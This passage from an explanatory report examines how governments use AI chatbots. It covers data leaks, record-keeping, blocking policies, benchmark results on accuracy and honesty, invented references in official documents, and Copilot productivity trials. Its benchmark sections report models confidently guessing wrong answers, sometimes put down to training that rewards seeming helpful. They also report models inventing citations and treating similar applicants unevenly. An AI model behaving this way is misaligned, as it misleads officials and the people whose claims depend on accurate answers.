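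Most of what is publicly known comes from anonymous officials, and none of it establishes that anyone outside OpenAI read the documents. It is clearer that the safeguards failed. For most staff, the department relied on a block that would have stopped the upload. An exception removed the block for one senior person and left only the warnings, which evidently didn't stop him.

### A child protection report in Victoria

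The Australian case is far better documented, because a regulator investigated it and published the findings. Around September 2023, a child protection worker in the state of Victoria used ChatGPT to draft a report for the Children's Court. The court would use the report to decide whether a young child needed protection from parents charged with sexual offences, though not against the child. The worker's manager reviewed and approved the report. About a week later, a lawyer in the department noticed its strange language and thin risk assessment, and suspected that the worker had used ChatGPT.

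The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024) describes a child protection report which recorded that the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes. In its worst passage, the report later counted the same doll among the parents' strengths because they had provided "age-appropriate toys". It also contained American spellings and sentences that made no sense. The department withdrew the report and submitted a new one, and the episode did not change the department's or the court's decisions.

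The worker admitted using ChatGPT to save time and to turn bullet points into polished paragraphs, but denied entering personal information. Nobody could check, because the conversation was in the worker's own account. The commissioner's office found on the balance of probabilities that the worker had entered names. The suspect passages were full of names, and removing and restoring them would have taken up the time the worker wanted to save. Someone who had missed the passage about the doll probably hadn't been careful elsewhere. Colleagues also described a demonstration in which the worker typed in clients' names. The finding is persuasive but still an inference, and the head of the department maintained that nobody could definitively confirm it. Removing the names might not have helped much, since the other details of a case can identify a family.

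The department had broken two of the state's privacy principles. One requires reasonable steps to protect personal information from unauthorised disclosure, and the other requires reasonable steps to keep it accurate. Under the second, a false account of a family counts as a privacy breach even if no text is sent outside the department, so a government chatbot on a secure server could also have caused a breach by writing the same sentence about the toys.

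The commissioner's office ordered the department to block child protection staff from using 15 named services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, from 5 November 2024 until 5 November 2026, and to keep scanning for similar ones. It also barred those staff from using Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business product. The department accepted the order and agreed that output from "even secure and sanctioned" tools threatens accuracy if staff don't check it enough.

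When the worker wrote the report, the department had general rules on technology and had briefed only its managers about generative AI. In October 2023 it told all staff to keep client information out of public tools. The commissioner's office thought this guidance broadly sound, but held that in child protection the risks were "too great to be managed by policy and guidance alone". The department couldn't see what staff typed into these tools, so it couldn't tell whether they followed the guidance.

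It is uncertain how far the practice had spread. The department reviewed 796 cases the worker's unit had handled over a year and found signs of ChatGPT in 100 of them. But the signs included sophisticated language and overly positive descriptions, which some people produce unaided, and the reviewers sometimes disagreed. The commissioner's office looked at nine examples and agreed that none had weakened the risk assessment as badly as the original report had. Across the department, nearly 900 of about 7,000 employees opened the ChatGPT website between July and December 2023. In April 2024 the chief information officer wrote to all of them asking for examples of safe and constructive use, and ten replied.

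The order was set to last two years and covered one group of staff, whose mistakes could leave a child in danger. The department could apply to lift the blocks early if models became better at understanding context or if its own controls improved. The case is therefore weak support for blocking chatbots for officials doing low-risk work, such as rewording a press release.

### What happens to the record

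Public bodies need records to show how they reached a decision, and in many countries people can request those records under freedom-of-information law. If an official uses a chatbot through a personal account, the conversation can easily be left out of both the official records and the responses to such requests.

The first well-known test involved Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, who had said publicly that he used ChatGPT. In January 2025 the journalist Chris Stokel-Walker asked for Kyle's entire ChatGPT history. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology withheld it the next month in its *Response* (2025). Stokel-Walker then narrowed the request to what Kyle had entered "in an official capacity", and the department released that part, according to London Freelance Branch's *What's been advising government on 'AI' policy?*. Kyle had asked why small businesses were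 slow to adopt AI and which podcasts to appear on, UKTN's *Tech secretary turns to ChatGPT for advice on AI, podcasts and quantum* (2025) reports.

Stokel-Walker (2025) describes the release as a legal precedent for chatbot conversations. That may be too strong, since one department's decision doesn't bind the others. But the reasoning behind the release seems sound. If a minister's emails about small businesses are official information, it would be odd for his ChatGPT questions on the same subject to be private.

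Departments told New Scientist that they kept no record of what thousands of civil servants had typed into Redbox. Jon Baines, a specialist at the law firm Mishcon de Reya, found this surprising, according to the firm's *UK Government use of AI* (2025). He noted that courts have not required public bodies to keep records before archiving, but argued that good practice may still mean keeping them.

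The public chatbot left a record that a journalist could obtain, but the approved assistant, Redbox, did not, partly because it stored text for only 30 days to protect confidential material. By contrast, the US Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection, and Freedom of Information* (2025) requires the owners of AI systems to keep prompts and answers as official records. If the Army follows this rule, it will be able to reconstruct the advice it received, but it will also have to protect a large store of its staff's prompts.

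Logs of website visits are a poor record of chatbot use. The Scottish Government's *Scottish Ministers usage of ChatGPT* reports no logged attempts by ministers to open ChatGPT on official devices during the period covered by one request. But the government keeps those logs for only six months, and they don't cover ministers' private phones.

Australia's Department of Finance requires staff to disclose their use of AI when its content significantly influences a decision on policy, advice or operations, or when no expert in the subject has checked it. They don't have to disclose routine drafting or summarising that they have reviewed and approved. A caseworker who approved the half-page summary that left out page 41 would probably have considered it routine and disclosed nothing.

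### From blocking to permission

On 26 October 2026, Sweden's government blocked ChatGPT and Claude on the work computers of the prime minister's staff and the ministries. Anyone who tries to open them is now redirected to Microsoft's Copilot. Some employees had been using services whose suppliers had no security agreement with the government, according to Il Post's *Il governo svedese ha bloccato l'accesso ad alcuni servizi di intelligenza artificiale* (2026). The government approved Copilot after a risk assessment and added further safeguards, which it won't describe.

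The ban applies to the browser versions of ChatGPT and Claude, according to Euronews' *Swedish government blocks ChatGPT and Claude. Here’s why* (2026). Some staff can still use both through an internal platform called Intric, according to InternetUA's *Уряд Швеції заблокував ChatGPT і Claude на службових комп’ютерах* (2026). Sweden therefore objects more to browser access and the missing agreement than to the models. The Swedish tax agency has imposed a similar block, and the debt enforcement authority is considering one. The change does little to address Europe's dependence on suppliers from outside the EU, which the Swedish government's *En molnpolicy för Sverige för ökad säkerhet, effektivitet och innovation* criticizes, because the government has just steered its staff from two American chatbots to a third.

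Canada and the UK have relied more on rules about what officials may enter into chatbots. The Government of Canada's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in your daily work* allows only suitable unclassified information in public tools and forbids anything protected or personal. The Cabinet Office's *Guidance to civil servants on use of generative AI* bars classified and sensitive material, and also anything that "reveals the intent of government" before it is public. Officials can easily miss this last category because a question can reveal intent even with no document attached. For example, asking ChatGPT for the best arguments for closing a particular hospital shows that the government may be planning to close it.

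Australia is the most permissive of the four. New guidance from its Digital Transformation Agency (2025), issued in October 2025, lets staff use public chatbots for information marked OFFICIAL, which covers routine government business, if their own agency agrees. They still may not enter personal information or anything with the next marking up, OFFICIAL: Sensitive. *Not sensitive?*, by the law firm Mallesons, describes this as a move from a cautionary position to one that encourages controlled access.

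Restrictions also depend on who supplies the chatbot, not only on what text staff enter. The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Policy Advisory* clears OpenAI, Anthropic and a list of certified hosting companies that includes Google and Microsoft. Agencies must assess any other supplier for foreign ownership, control or influence before they give staff access. Sweden blocks the websites of OpenAI and Anthropic, but the two governments disagree less than this suggests, because Australian staff may enter only text that isn't sensitive and must assume that it could become public. The Parliament of Australia is more cautious and warns its users to enter only information that is already public.

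The Australian rule relies on every official to judge every piece of text correctly, even when rushing to meet a deadline, whereas Sweden uses software to apply the same block to everyone. A block is more reliable, but it also prevents harmless uses, such as asking ChatGPT for a spreadsheet formula. Officials lose little where an approved tool answers the same question just as well.

US federal agencies have set different policies on ChatGPT. The Department of Homeland Security blocked it for most of its staff in 2025, while the health department asked all of its employees to start using it.

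### Do bans push staff to personal accounts?

Australia's main argument for allowing public chatbots is that officials will use them despite strict rules, but out of their agency's sight. The Australian Government's *Managing access to public generative AI tools* warns agencies that restrictive policies drive "significant shadow usage outside organisational oversight". An official whose computer blocks ChatGPT can still photograph a letter and upload it from her phone, and her department then doesn't even have a log of the visit.

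Surveys find a lot of unapproved use. The NCSC cites research in which 71% of employees had used AI tools their employer had not approved. Heaton traces the figure to research on UK employees by Microsoft, which sells an approved alternative. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, June 2026) reported that two-thirds of office workers admitted to secretly using banned tools. Both figures describe workers in general, and civil servants may behave differently because they handle secrets and can be disciplined for leaking them.

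Neither figure shows that bans cause the hidden use. Testing that would require comparing similar offices with and without a ban. In Victoria, nearly 900 people opened ChatGPT when the department had not blocked it and, for the first months, had no specific rules about it. They seem to have opened it because it was useful and free. A ban might have moved some of them to their phones and stopped others, but nobody knows in what proportion.

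The argument is strongest against a ban that offers no alternative. Heaton, a technology consultant, makes roughly this case, writing that people who paste a customer's email into a chatbot usually have a job to do and no better option. The argument is much weaker against Sweden's approach, where the blocked page leads staff straight to an approved tool, provided that the tool is good enough.

Agencies can also restrict what staff do in a public chatbot without blocking access to it. The Australian guidance suggests warning screens, software that detects sensitive data as it leaves, and upload blockers, which let people type but not attach files. An upload blocker might well have prevented the upload of the CISA documents, but it would not stop a caseworker from pasting in the text of a hospital letter.

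In Victoria, an order barred child protection workers from using the business version of Copilot as well as public chatbots, which left them with no approved AI tool for drafting. The department had to report to the commissioner's office every six months on how well the blocks were working, but it could log use only on its own equipment, not on workers' personal devices.

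## How often are the answers wrong, and which errors matter?

An approved assistant keeps a claimant's file inside the department, but it can still give a wrong answer. The harm depends on what the error changes and whether anyone is likely to notice it. A misspelt street name in a briefing usually does no harm, but a claimant can lose months of benefit if the assistant misses a hospital letter.

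### Seven kinds of error

These kinds of error matter most in official work. The examples are invented.

| Error | Example | How an official could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact or source | A briefing on late claims cites a tribunal decision that never happened. | Look up the decision |
| Omission of a decisive point | The summary of the warehouse worker's file leaves out the hospital letter on page 41. | Read the whole file |
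| Outdated rule | The assistant gives the 13-week limit from the superseded staff guide. | Check whether the guide is still in force |
| Rule from the wrong jurisdiction | A housing officer in Glasgow asks how a landlord can end a tenancy and gets the English procedure. | Know that Scottish law differs |
| Misread table | The model gives a single claimant the rate from the column for couples. | Compare the figure with the original table |
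| Uneven treatment of groups | Two people with the same work history apply for a training grant, and the model recommends only the one with a local surname. | Compare many similar cases |
| Answer without knowledge | A caseworker asks whether the claimant phoned in March. The model answers "no", although the file contains no phone records. | Check what the answer is based on |

Invented sources get the most publicity, but an official can quickly catch one by trying to look it up. Omissions are harder to find, because checking every sentence of a summary won't reveal what it left out. Uneven treatment doesn't show up in a single file, because each recommendation can look reasonable by itself.

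Whom an error harms also matters. If an outdated rule leads the department to pay someone it shouldn't, it can try to recover the money. If the rule leads it to wrongly refuse a claim, the mistake may stand unless the claimant appeals, and a claimant who trusts the refusal letter has little reason to appeal.

### Public-service questions answered from memory

The largest test on government information is *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), from the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit. The researchers collected 2,781 pages from gov.uk, the British government's website, and had a language model use them to write questions and expected answers in the style of people asking for advice on online forums. This produced 22,066 pairs on subjects such as benefits, tax and immigration. The researchers put 7,355 of the questions to most of the 11 models, and a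 sample of 500 to four ChatGPT models. The models had no search tool or documents.

A smaller language model then split each answer into separate claims and checked them against the expected answer. The score combines two fractions:

precision = supported claims / all claims in the answer

recall = supported claims / facts in the expected answer (at most 1)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

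Suppose the expected answer about a carer's benefit contains eight facts, and the model makes ten claims, six of which are supported. Precision is 0.6, recall is 0.75 and F1 is 0.67. The claimant gets four unsupported claims and misses two facts.

With a basic prompt, average scores ranged from 0.75 for Kimi K2 to 0.87 for Claude 4.5 Haiku. ChatGPT 5.2 had a median of 0.96 but a mean of 0.81, so its typical answer was nearly perfect but a minority were very poor. An official who has had twenty good answers in a row has no particular reason to suspect that the next is one of the poor ones.

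The models rarely declined to answer. No model declined more than 1.4% of questions with the basic prompt, and the highest rate stayed under 2% when the researchers first showed the models three sample exchanges. The models also wrote too much, making between 5 and 17 more claims per answer than the expected answer contained. Asking them to write less may not help, because five of the six models that made fewer claims after seeing the samples also became less accurate.

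A score of 0.87 doesn't mean that 87% of the answers were right. The scoring counts a true statement against the model if the expected answer omits it, but it may also have been lenient. Claude's answers made about 17 more claims than the expected answers, which averaged 500 characters, yet its high score implies that most of its claims counted as supported. A text that short can hardly support that many different claims, so either Claude's answers were repetitive or the scoring model was lenient. However, Majithia and colleagues compared the scoring model's verdicts with people's on a sample of 100 outputs and found close agreement.

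For officials whose tools answer from supplied documents, this test is mainly a warning about answers given without those documents. It applies to the Redbox users who skipped the document feature, but it doesn't measure how often a model misreads a passage it has been given. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones probably know more.

### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

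Officials in Amsterdam told researchers that they could accept a model that failed to answer, as long as it was open about its limits. Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026), in *From Values to Benchmarks*, turned that preference into a test for the city. They wrote 530 Dutch prompts that a model should not simply answer, because each one asked for the latest information, rested on a false premise, left out a necessary detail, called for specialist expertise or involved something other than text. A model's "honesty" score is the share of these prompts on which it acknowledged the problem.

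In one prompt, Apertus, a Swiss model, was asked who had been the first female prime minister of the Netherlands, which had never had one. It named Dries van Agt, a man who was prime minister from 1977 to 1982. The explanation that no woman had held the office came only later in the answer.

The researchers tested 31 models and compared honesty with "factuality", a score based on multiple-choice questions:

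| Model | Factuality | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| Mistral Medium | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Mistral Small | 0.70 | 0.41 |

GPT-5 scored slightly higher on knowledge than the older GPT-4o but acknowledged its limits a third as often. Samson and colleagues describe GPT-5's honesty score as the lowest of all, though four smaller models scored lower in their results. They suggest that developers have trained newer models to seem helpful, which rewards confident answers.

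Some of the gap may come from the test. The researchers turned off or minimized the models' step-by-step reasoning, which may have handicapped GPT-5. No model scored above 0.12 on the prompts about specialist expertise, where a disclaimer is less necessary if the model can answer correctly. But on prompts that needed up-to-date information, GPT-5 scored 0.10 and GPT-4o scored 0.61. The test's design does not easily explain that difference, and these prompts are the most similar to a question about a benefit rule that changed last spring.

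The factuality scores are less useful to a Dutch official because they come from machine-translated questions about general knowledge, science and common misconceptions, none of which were designed to test Dutch administrative rules. Amsterdam's experts also wanted a test of answers drawn from the city's own documents, but Samson and colleagues found no Dutch benchmark of that kind based on government data.

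Newer models can be tested for guessing with a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Most tests give a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same score of zero, so a model can only gain by guessing, but this one deducts points for wrong answers (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). The current version has 3,000 open questions in law, health, business and other fields (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*).

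The company also reports what it calls a hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as follows:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate therefore leaves out every question that the model got right. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. Results from autumn 2026 differ enormously:

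| Model and reasoning setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% |

The two GPT figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The figures for Claude Opus and for Carbon's high setting come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Carbon guessed more often at the higher setting, so longer reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model more cautious.

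The 59% in the top row is the share of wrong answers among the questions GPT-6.2 Astra failed to answer correctly. The highest accuracy on the test was 79%, for Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 Astra scored below that, so it failed to answer at least 21% of the questions correctly. It therefore gave wrong answers to at least about 12% of all questions (59% of 21%). By the same reasoning, Gemini 4 Argon gave wrong answers to less than 4% of all questions, whatever its accuracy.

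An official would get more correct answers from Claude Fable 5.2 than from any other model tested, but when it lacked the answer, it still guessed more often than not. It answered 79% of the questions correctly, and its net score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) was 67. It must therefore have answered about 12% wrongly and only about 9% partly or not at all.

These figures go out of date quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had fallen from 92% to 51% when GPT-6 Astra was released. Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions in October, so the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't show that OpenAI's models have become worse.

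The models in this test answered without documents, so the rates don't apply directly to an assistant that retrieves them. They matter when retrieval finds nothing useful, because a model that tends to guess may then answer from memory. The tool's design also matters, as the archive-only system that Einarsson and colleagues tested usually reported when it had found nothing useful. A department can test its own assistant by removing a document from the store and asking a question that only that document answers.

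### Reading long documents

GDP.pdf, a test from the data company Surge AI, is closer to an official's work. Models answer questions about 100 professional documents, totalling 4,592 pages, and must combine text with tables, charts, footnotes and exclusions. Experts wrote 1,275 criteria for the answers, and a model passes a task only if it meets every criterion for that task.

The best model in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, passed 33.2% of the tasks, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol passed 28.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 26.2%. The standard is strict because a model must meet every criterion to pass, and there are about 13 per document. If a model met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all 13 about a third of the time (0.92^13 ≈ 0.34). The best model may therefore have got most of each answer right and still missed something in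 about two out of three answers.

Whether that is good enough depends on what the model missed. If the question is whether a claimant qualifies, the missing item could be the footnote that excludes people who live abroad. The published results don't rank the test's criteria by how much they matter, so a department can't tell how many of the failures would have changed a decision. The test does show that a model can give an incomplete answer even when it has the right document. The task may be harder still with a tool such as Redbox, which can lose a table's layout.

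A newer version of a model can also leave out more than the old one. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol on a test of questions about software, and Artificial Analysis found that it was more likely to omit key facts. A department whose supplier replaces the model should repeat its tests, even if the new version ranks higher overall.

### Different treatment for similar people

The Amsterdam researchers also tested for bias, partly through simulated hiring decisions in Dutch. They measured the largest gap between groups in how often the model made a favourable decision. A score of 0.10 means a gap of ten percentage points.

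The results depended heavily on how the prompts were worded. Google's Gemma 3 27B had a 23-point gap between genders when prompts were framed around gender, and no gap when they were framed around applicants' names. GPT-5's gap by country of origin was 15 points with the gender-framed prompts and 3 with the name-framed ones. A department that tested only the name-framed prompts would conclude that both models were close to fair.

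More expensive models were not consistently less biased. Samson and colleagues conclude that an organisation has to test for bias separately, whatever a model's price or abilities. They leave open whether a good score in a hiring test predicts fair treatment in benefits work. Supplying the model with documents doesn't solve the problem of bias, because a claimant's file usually includes their name, age and place of birth. To test for bias, a department would need to run the same file many times, changing only those details.

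### Sorting consultation responses with Consult

Consult is one of the tools the UK government kept when it closed Redbox. Officials use it after a public consultation, when they may have thousands of written responses to read. A language model proposes a list of themes for each question, such as "practitioners should need a licence". Officials edit the list, and the model then assigns each response to one or more themes.

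The Incubator for AI, which built Consult, evaluated it on a Scottish Government consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures, such as lip fillers. More than 2,000 people and organisations responded. Officials reviewed the themes the model had assigned and corrected those they disagreed with. Measured against the corrected themes, the model's assignments had an average F1 score of 0.76.

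Here precision is the share of the model's labels that officials kept, and recall is the share of the final labels that the model had found. If both were 0.76, officials removed about a quarter of the model's labels and added about a quarter of the final ones. The government announced that the results were nearly identical to those of officials. That is a fair description of which themes were most common, since mistakes in both directions partly cancel out over 2,000 responses, but not of the individual labels.

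The comparison probably overstates the tool's accuracy somewhat, because officials saw the model's labels before choosing their own. But a score of 1.0 would be an unreasonable target, since two people who sort the same responses independently also disagree. A fair test would compare the model's agreement with each person to the two people's agreement with each other.

Consult works from supplied documents on a real government task, so its evaluation is more relevant to officials than a general knowledge test. However, the evaluation covers sorting, not writing answers. Counting themes can also miss the most important response. If one clinic out of 2,000 respondents points out that the proposed licence conflicts with an existing law, its letter may be the only one that should change the policy.

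### Forty claims in a briefing

A small error rate adds up over a long document. Suppose a model drafts a briefing with 40 factual claims, each with a 2% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent. Each claim has a 0.98 chance of being right, so the chance that all 40 are right is 0.98^40, or about 45%. The chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.98^40 ≈ 0.55

If a model gets 98% of its claims right and its errors are independent, more than half of 40-claim briefings would contain at least one error. Halving the error rate to 1% would lower that share only to 33%. To keep it below 5%, the model could be wrong no more than about once in 780 claims.

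In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent, because several claims often depend on one source. For example, the 40 claims might come in ten groups of four, with each group based on one document and all four claims wrong if that document is out of date. With a 2% risk for each group, the chance that a briefing contains an error falls to 18%. The average stays at 0.8 errors per briefing, so fewer briefings contain errors, but those that do have at least four. These errors are also harder to spot, because claims from the same outdated document will agree with each other.

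The 2% is an illustration, and the true rate depends on the subject and the tool. Many errors would also be harmless. If only one in five would affect a minister's decision, the chance that a briefing contains a serious error is about 15%. That calculation covers only the claims in the text, not facts the model left out.

### False references in South Africa and Australia

On 26 April 2026 South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the country's draft national policy on AI because its reference list contained fictitious sources, apparently invented by an AI tool. The government had published the draft for comment 16 days earlier. Malatsi said the fictitious references were more than a technical issue and had compromised the draft's integrity and credibility.

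The draft had gone through an impact assessment and review by groups of senior officials from across the government, and the cabinet had approved it in March. The department suspended four officials, including a chief director, during an internal investigation. It appointed two law firms to manage the disciplinary process and review its policy documents.

False references don't prove that the proposals were bad. Some commentators wanted to save parts of the draft, such as a fund to compensate people harmed by AI when liability is unclear. But a reader who found one invented source could no longer assume that the others supported the text, and the department would have had to check them all before continuing with the consultation.

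In the Australian case, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the system that penalizes jobseekers who miss their obligations. After the department published the report in 2025, Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that didn't exist, some attributed to real scholars. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

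A corrected version, published in October 2025, disclosed that Deloitte had used GPT-4o on a system the department licensed and hosted. This arrangement protected the department's information but didn't prevent the errors in the references. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee, though it didn't publicly blame the model for the errors.

The department said that the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed. Rudge was less reassured, because Deloitte had replaced some of the invented references with several real ones each, which suggested to him that the original claims had not been based on any particular evidence. If he was right, checking that every reference existed would have caught the false titles but not this problem. Someone would have had to open each source and see whether it supported the sentence that cited it.

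## Do assistants save officials time and improve their work?

An assistant that makes mistakes can still be worth having if it saves more time than staff spend checking and correcting its work. Most of the public evidence comes from trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside Word, Outlook, Teams, Excel and PowerPoint and can answer questions using files its user has permission to open. Three British trials began in autumn 2024. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covers 12 public bodies and is the source of the widely repeated claim that Copilot saves a civil servant 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) and the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) each cover one department.

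| | Cross-government | Trade department (DBT) | Work and pensions department (DWP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences | 20,000 | 1,000 | 3,549 |
| Who got them | Departments received shares in line with their staff numbers | About 70% volunteers, 30% picked at random | Volunteers and people whom colleagues nominated, first come, first served |
| Who supplied data | 7,115 users | 300 users | 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users |
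| Main measure | Users' estimates of minutes saved per day | Diaries of each use over a week | Time spent on eight tasks, users against non-users |
| Main result | 26 minutes a day | From 1.3 hours saved per draft to 0.6 hours lost per scheduling task | 19 minutes a day |

DBT and DWP both took part in the cross-government trial, so the three evaluations probably cover some of the same people and are not independent of one another.

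### Where the 26 minutes came from

The Government Digital Service (GDS), the government's central digital team, surveyed users towards the end of a three-month Copilot trial. Users estimated how much time Copilot saved them on an average day by choosing a band, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". GDS replaced each band with its midpoint, counted the top band as 60 minutes and calculated an average of 26 minutes a day. Over about 225 working days, that comes to 97.5 hours, or the 13 working days a year that GDS also reports.

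The Copilot trial did not time officials' work. Officials had to guess how long the day's emails would have taken without the tool. The trial also had no comparison group of similar staff working without Copilot, so there was no way to see what would have happened anyway.

Survey respondents were also more likely to use Copilot than licence holders as a whole. About 20% of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days, but only 2% of respondents said they hadn't used it at all. These measures differ slightly, but the gap is large. Respondents made up 36% of the 20,000 licence holders. If everyone else had saved nothing, the average saving would fall from 26 minutes to about 9. That assumption is deliberately harsh, and the method also understated some savings, because it counted an official who saved two hours a day as saving only one.

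Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, chair of the parliamentary committee that examines public spending, complained in a 2026 letter that the government's digital roadmap gave little detail on how and when its initiatives would deliver the expected productivity gains. Public bodies buy licences based on figures like the 26 minutes, so the quality of the estimates matters. Constantin (2026), in *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff*, reports that the health service decided on the rollout after a 30,000-person trial with a reported saving of 43 minutes a day.

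### Counting wasted work as time lost

DBT asked for more detail. Its licence holders kept a diary for a week, mostly in November 2024, and recorded each task for which they used Copilot. They wrote down how long the task took and how long they thought it would have taken otherwise. The basic calculation is:

time saved = estimated time without Copilot − time with Copilot

The diary also asked whether they had used the output, and whether they would have done the task at all without a licence. If the answer to either question was no, DBT counted the whole time spent with Copilot as a loss. Four invented tasks from one official's week show how much difference this makes:

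| Task | Estimate without | Time with | What happened | Basic saving | Adjusted saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing on late claims | 3 h | 1 h | She used it | 2 h | 2 h |
| Note of a meeting | 1 h | 0.5 h | She used it | 0.5 h | 0.5 h |
| Slides for a director | 2 h | 1.5 h | She threw them away | 0.5 h | −1.5 h |
| Picture for a newsletter | 1.5 h | 0.5 h | She used it, but would not otherwise have made one | 1 h | −0.5 h |
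| Average | | | | 1 h | 0.125 h |

The average saving falls from an hour per task to seven and a half minutes. The rule is reasonable for the slides, because the official spent an hour and a half on them and still has a presentation to write. It is harder to justify for the newsletter picture. The half-hour spent on the picture may have been worthwhile if it made people read the newsletter, but the rule gives extra work no value.

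DBT's real figures, in average hours per task, changed in the same direction:

| Task | Uses recorded | Basic saving | Adjusted saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a report or briefing | 114 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Data analysis | 48 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Presentations | 81 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Generating images | 22 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling | 14 | 0 | −0.6 |

Much of the time saved on drafting remained because people used most of the drafts and would have needed them anyway. The time saved on presentations disappeared entirely. Copilot's poor result for scheduling comes from only 14 uses and could easily be due to who happened to record them.

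Multiplying each task's adjusted saving by the number of uses gives a total of roughly 610 hours for the 300 people who returned usable diaries. That is about two hours each over the week, or 25 minutes a working day, almost exactly the cross-government figure. The agreement offers limited reassurance, because both trials depend on officials' guesses about how long tasks would otherwise have taken. DBT's adjustment removes wasted and extra work but can't correct those guesses. The diary's response rate was also only 32%.

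DBT gave about 300 licences to staff picked at random, so it could have run a proper experiment by comparing them with similar staff who weren't picked. But staff without licences kept no diaries, and only 18% of the usable diaries, about 54, came from the random group. DBT found no significant difference in satisfaction between volunteers and the random group. This is mildly encouraging, but a comparison with 54 people would detect only a fairly large difference.

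### Eleven people under observation

To check the diaries, DBT researchers watched 11 people do set tasks on a shared screen, some with Copilot and some without. A second analyst then scored the results from 1 to 5 without knowing who had used it.

| Task | People with / without Copilot | Minutes with / without | Accuracy with / without | Quality with / without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising two reports | 3 / 2 | 12:37 / 41:34 | 4 / 2.5 | 4 / 3 |
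| Writing an email | 3 / 2 | 7:30 / 7:43 | 4.3 / 4 | 4.7 / 3.5 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 3 / 3 | 25:01 / 20:33 | 1.5 / 2.7 | 1.5 / 2.7 |
| Making a PowerPoint slide | 3 / 3 | 10:47 / 18:30 | 1.5 / 5 | 1 / 2 |

Copilot users summarised the reports in under a third of the time, and their summaries were better. They were slower and less accurate on the spreadsheet task. They finished the slide nearly eight minutes sooner, but it was bad, which suggests why people might throw such slides away.

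The groups were very small. One slow reader in a group of two could produce much of the 29-minute gap on summaries, and the Department for Business and Trade treats the sessions only as a supplement to the diaries. The results still raise doubt about the diaries, in which people reported that Copilot saved them time on data analysis. Their own analyses may have been easier than the test, or people may be poor judges of how long a task would have taken without Copilot. If they are poor judges, every self-reported figure is in doubt.

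### Users against non-users

DWP's trial is the best designed of the three because it also surveyed people without Copilot, drawn from the same business areas and grades as the users. But DWP gave licences only to central office staff, so the trial included nobody who does the work of the caseworker handling the warehouse worker's claim.

In February and March 2025 both groups reported how much time they spent each day on eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information. They chose from time bands, and DWP counted each answer as the lowest value in its band, so "15 to 30 minutes" became 15. It then used regression, a statistical method that in effect compares users with non-users of the same grade, age, sex, job and so on.

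After those adjustments the difference was 11 minutes. It rose to 19 when the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) also adjusted for interest in AI. DWP explains that enthusiasts may spend longer on these tasks anyway, for instance because they like to refine their emails, and this would hide part of Copilot's effect. That is plausible, and DWP had chosen its fullest set of adjustments before it collected the data, so it didn't pick the larger number afterwards.

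But DWP asked users about their initial interest only after they had used Copilot for months. Someone who came to love the tool may wrongly remember being keen from the start. If using Copilot changed the answers, adjusting for them can bias the estimate in either direction. The two groups also differed greatly in their initial interest, so there were few very keen non-users to compare with the keen users. A range of 11 to 19 minutes describes the evidence better than 19 alone.

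It is also unclear whether the 19 minutes is a figure for the whole day. It is the average of eight estimates, from 9 minutes for meeting notes to 26 for searching. They add up to 155 minutes, about a third of a working day, but only 30% of users said that Copilot saved them more than an hour. So the 19 minutes can't simply be treated as a more cautious estimate of the same thing as the 26-minute figure cited earlier.

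Results for individual tasks also differ between trials. Using an assistant for scheduling saved 19 minutes a day at DWP and 9 in the cross-government survey, but added 36 minutes per task in DBT's diaries. Meeting notes produced the smallest saving at DWP but one of the larger ones at DBT. Some of the difference comes from measuring time per day in some trials and per task in another, but a change of units shouldn't turn a saving into a loss. These inconsistencies are a reason not to plan staffing around any single task figure.

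### Similar surveys in Australia and Canada

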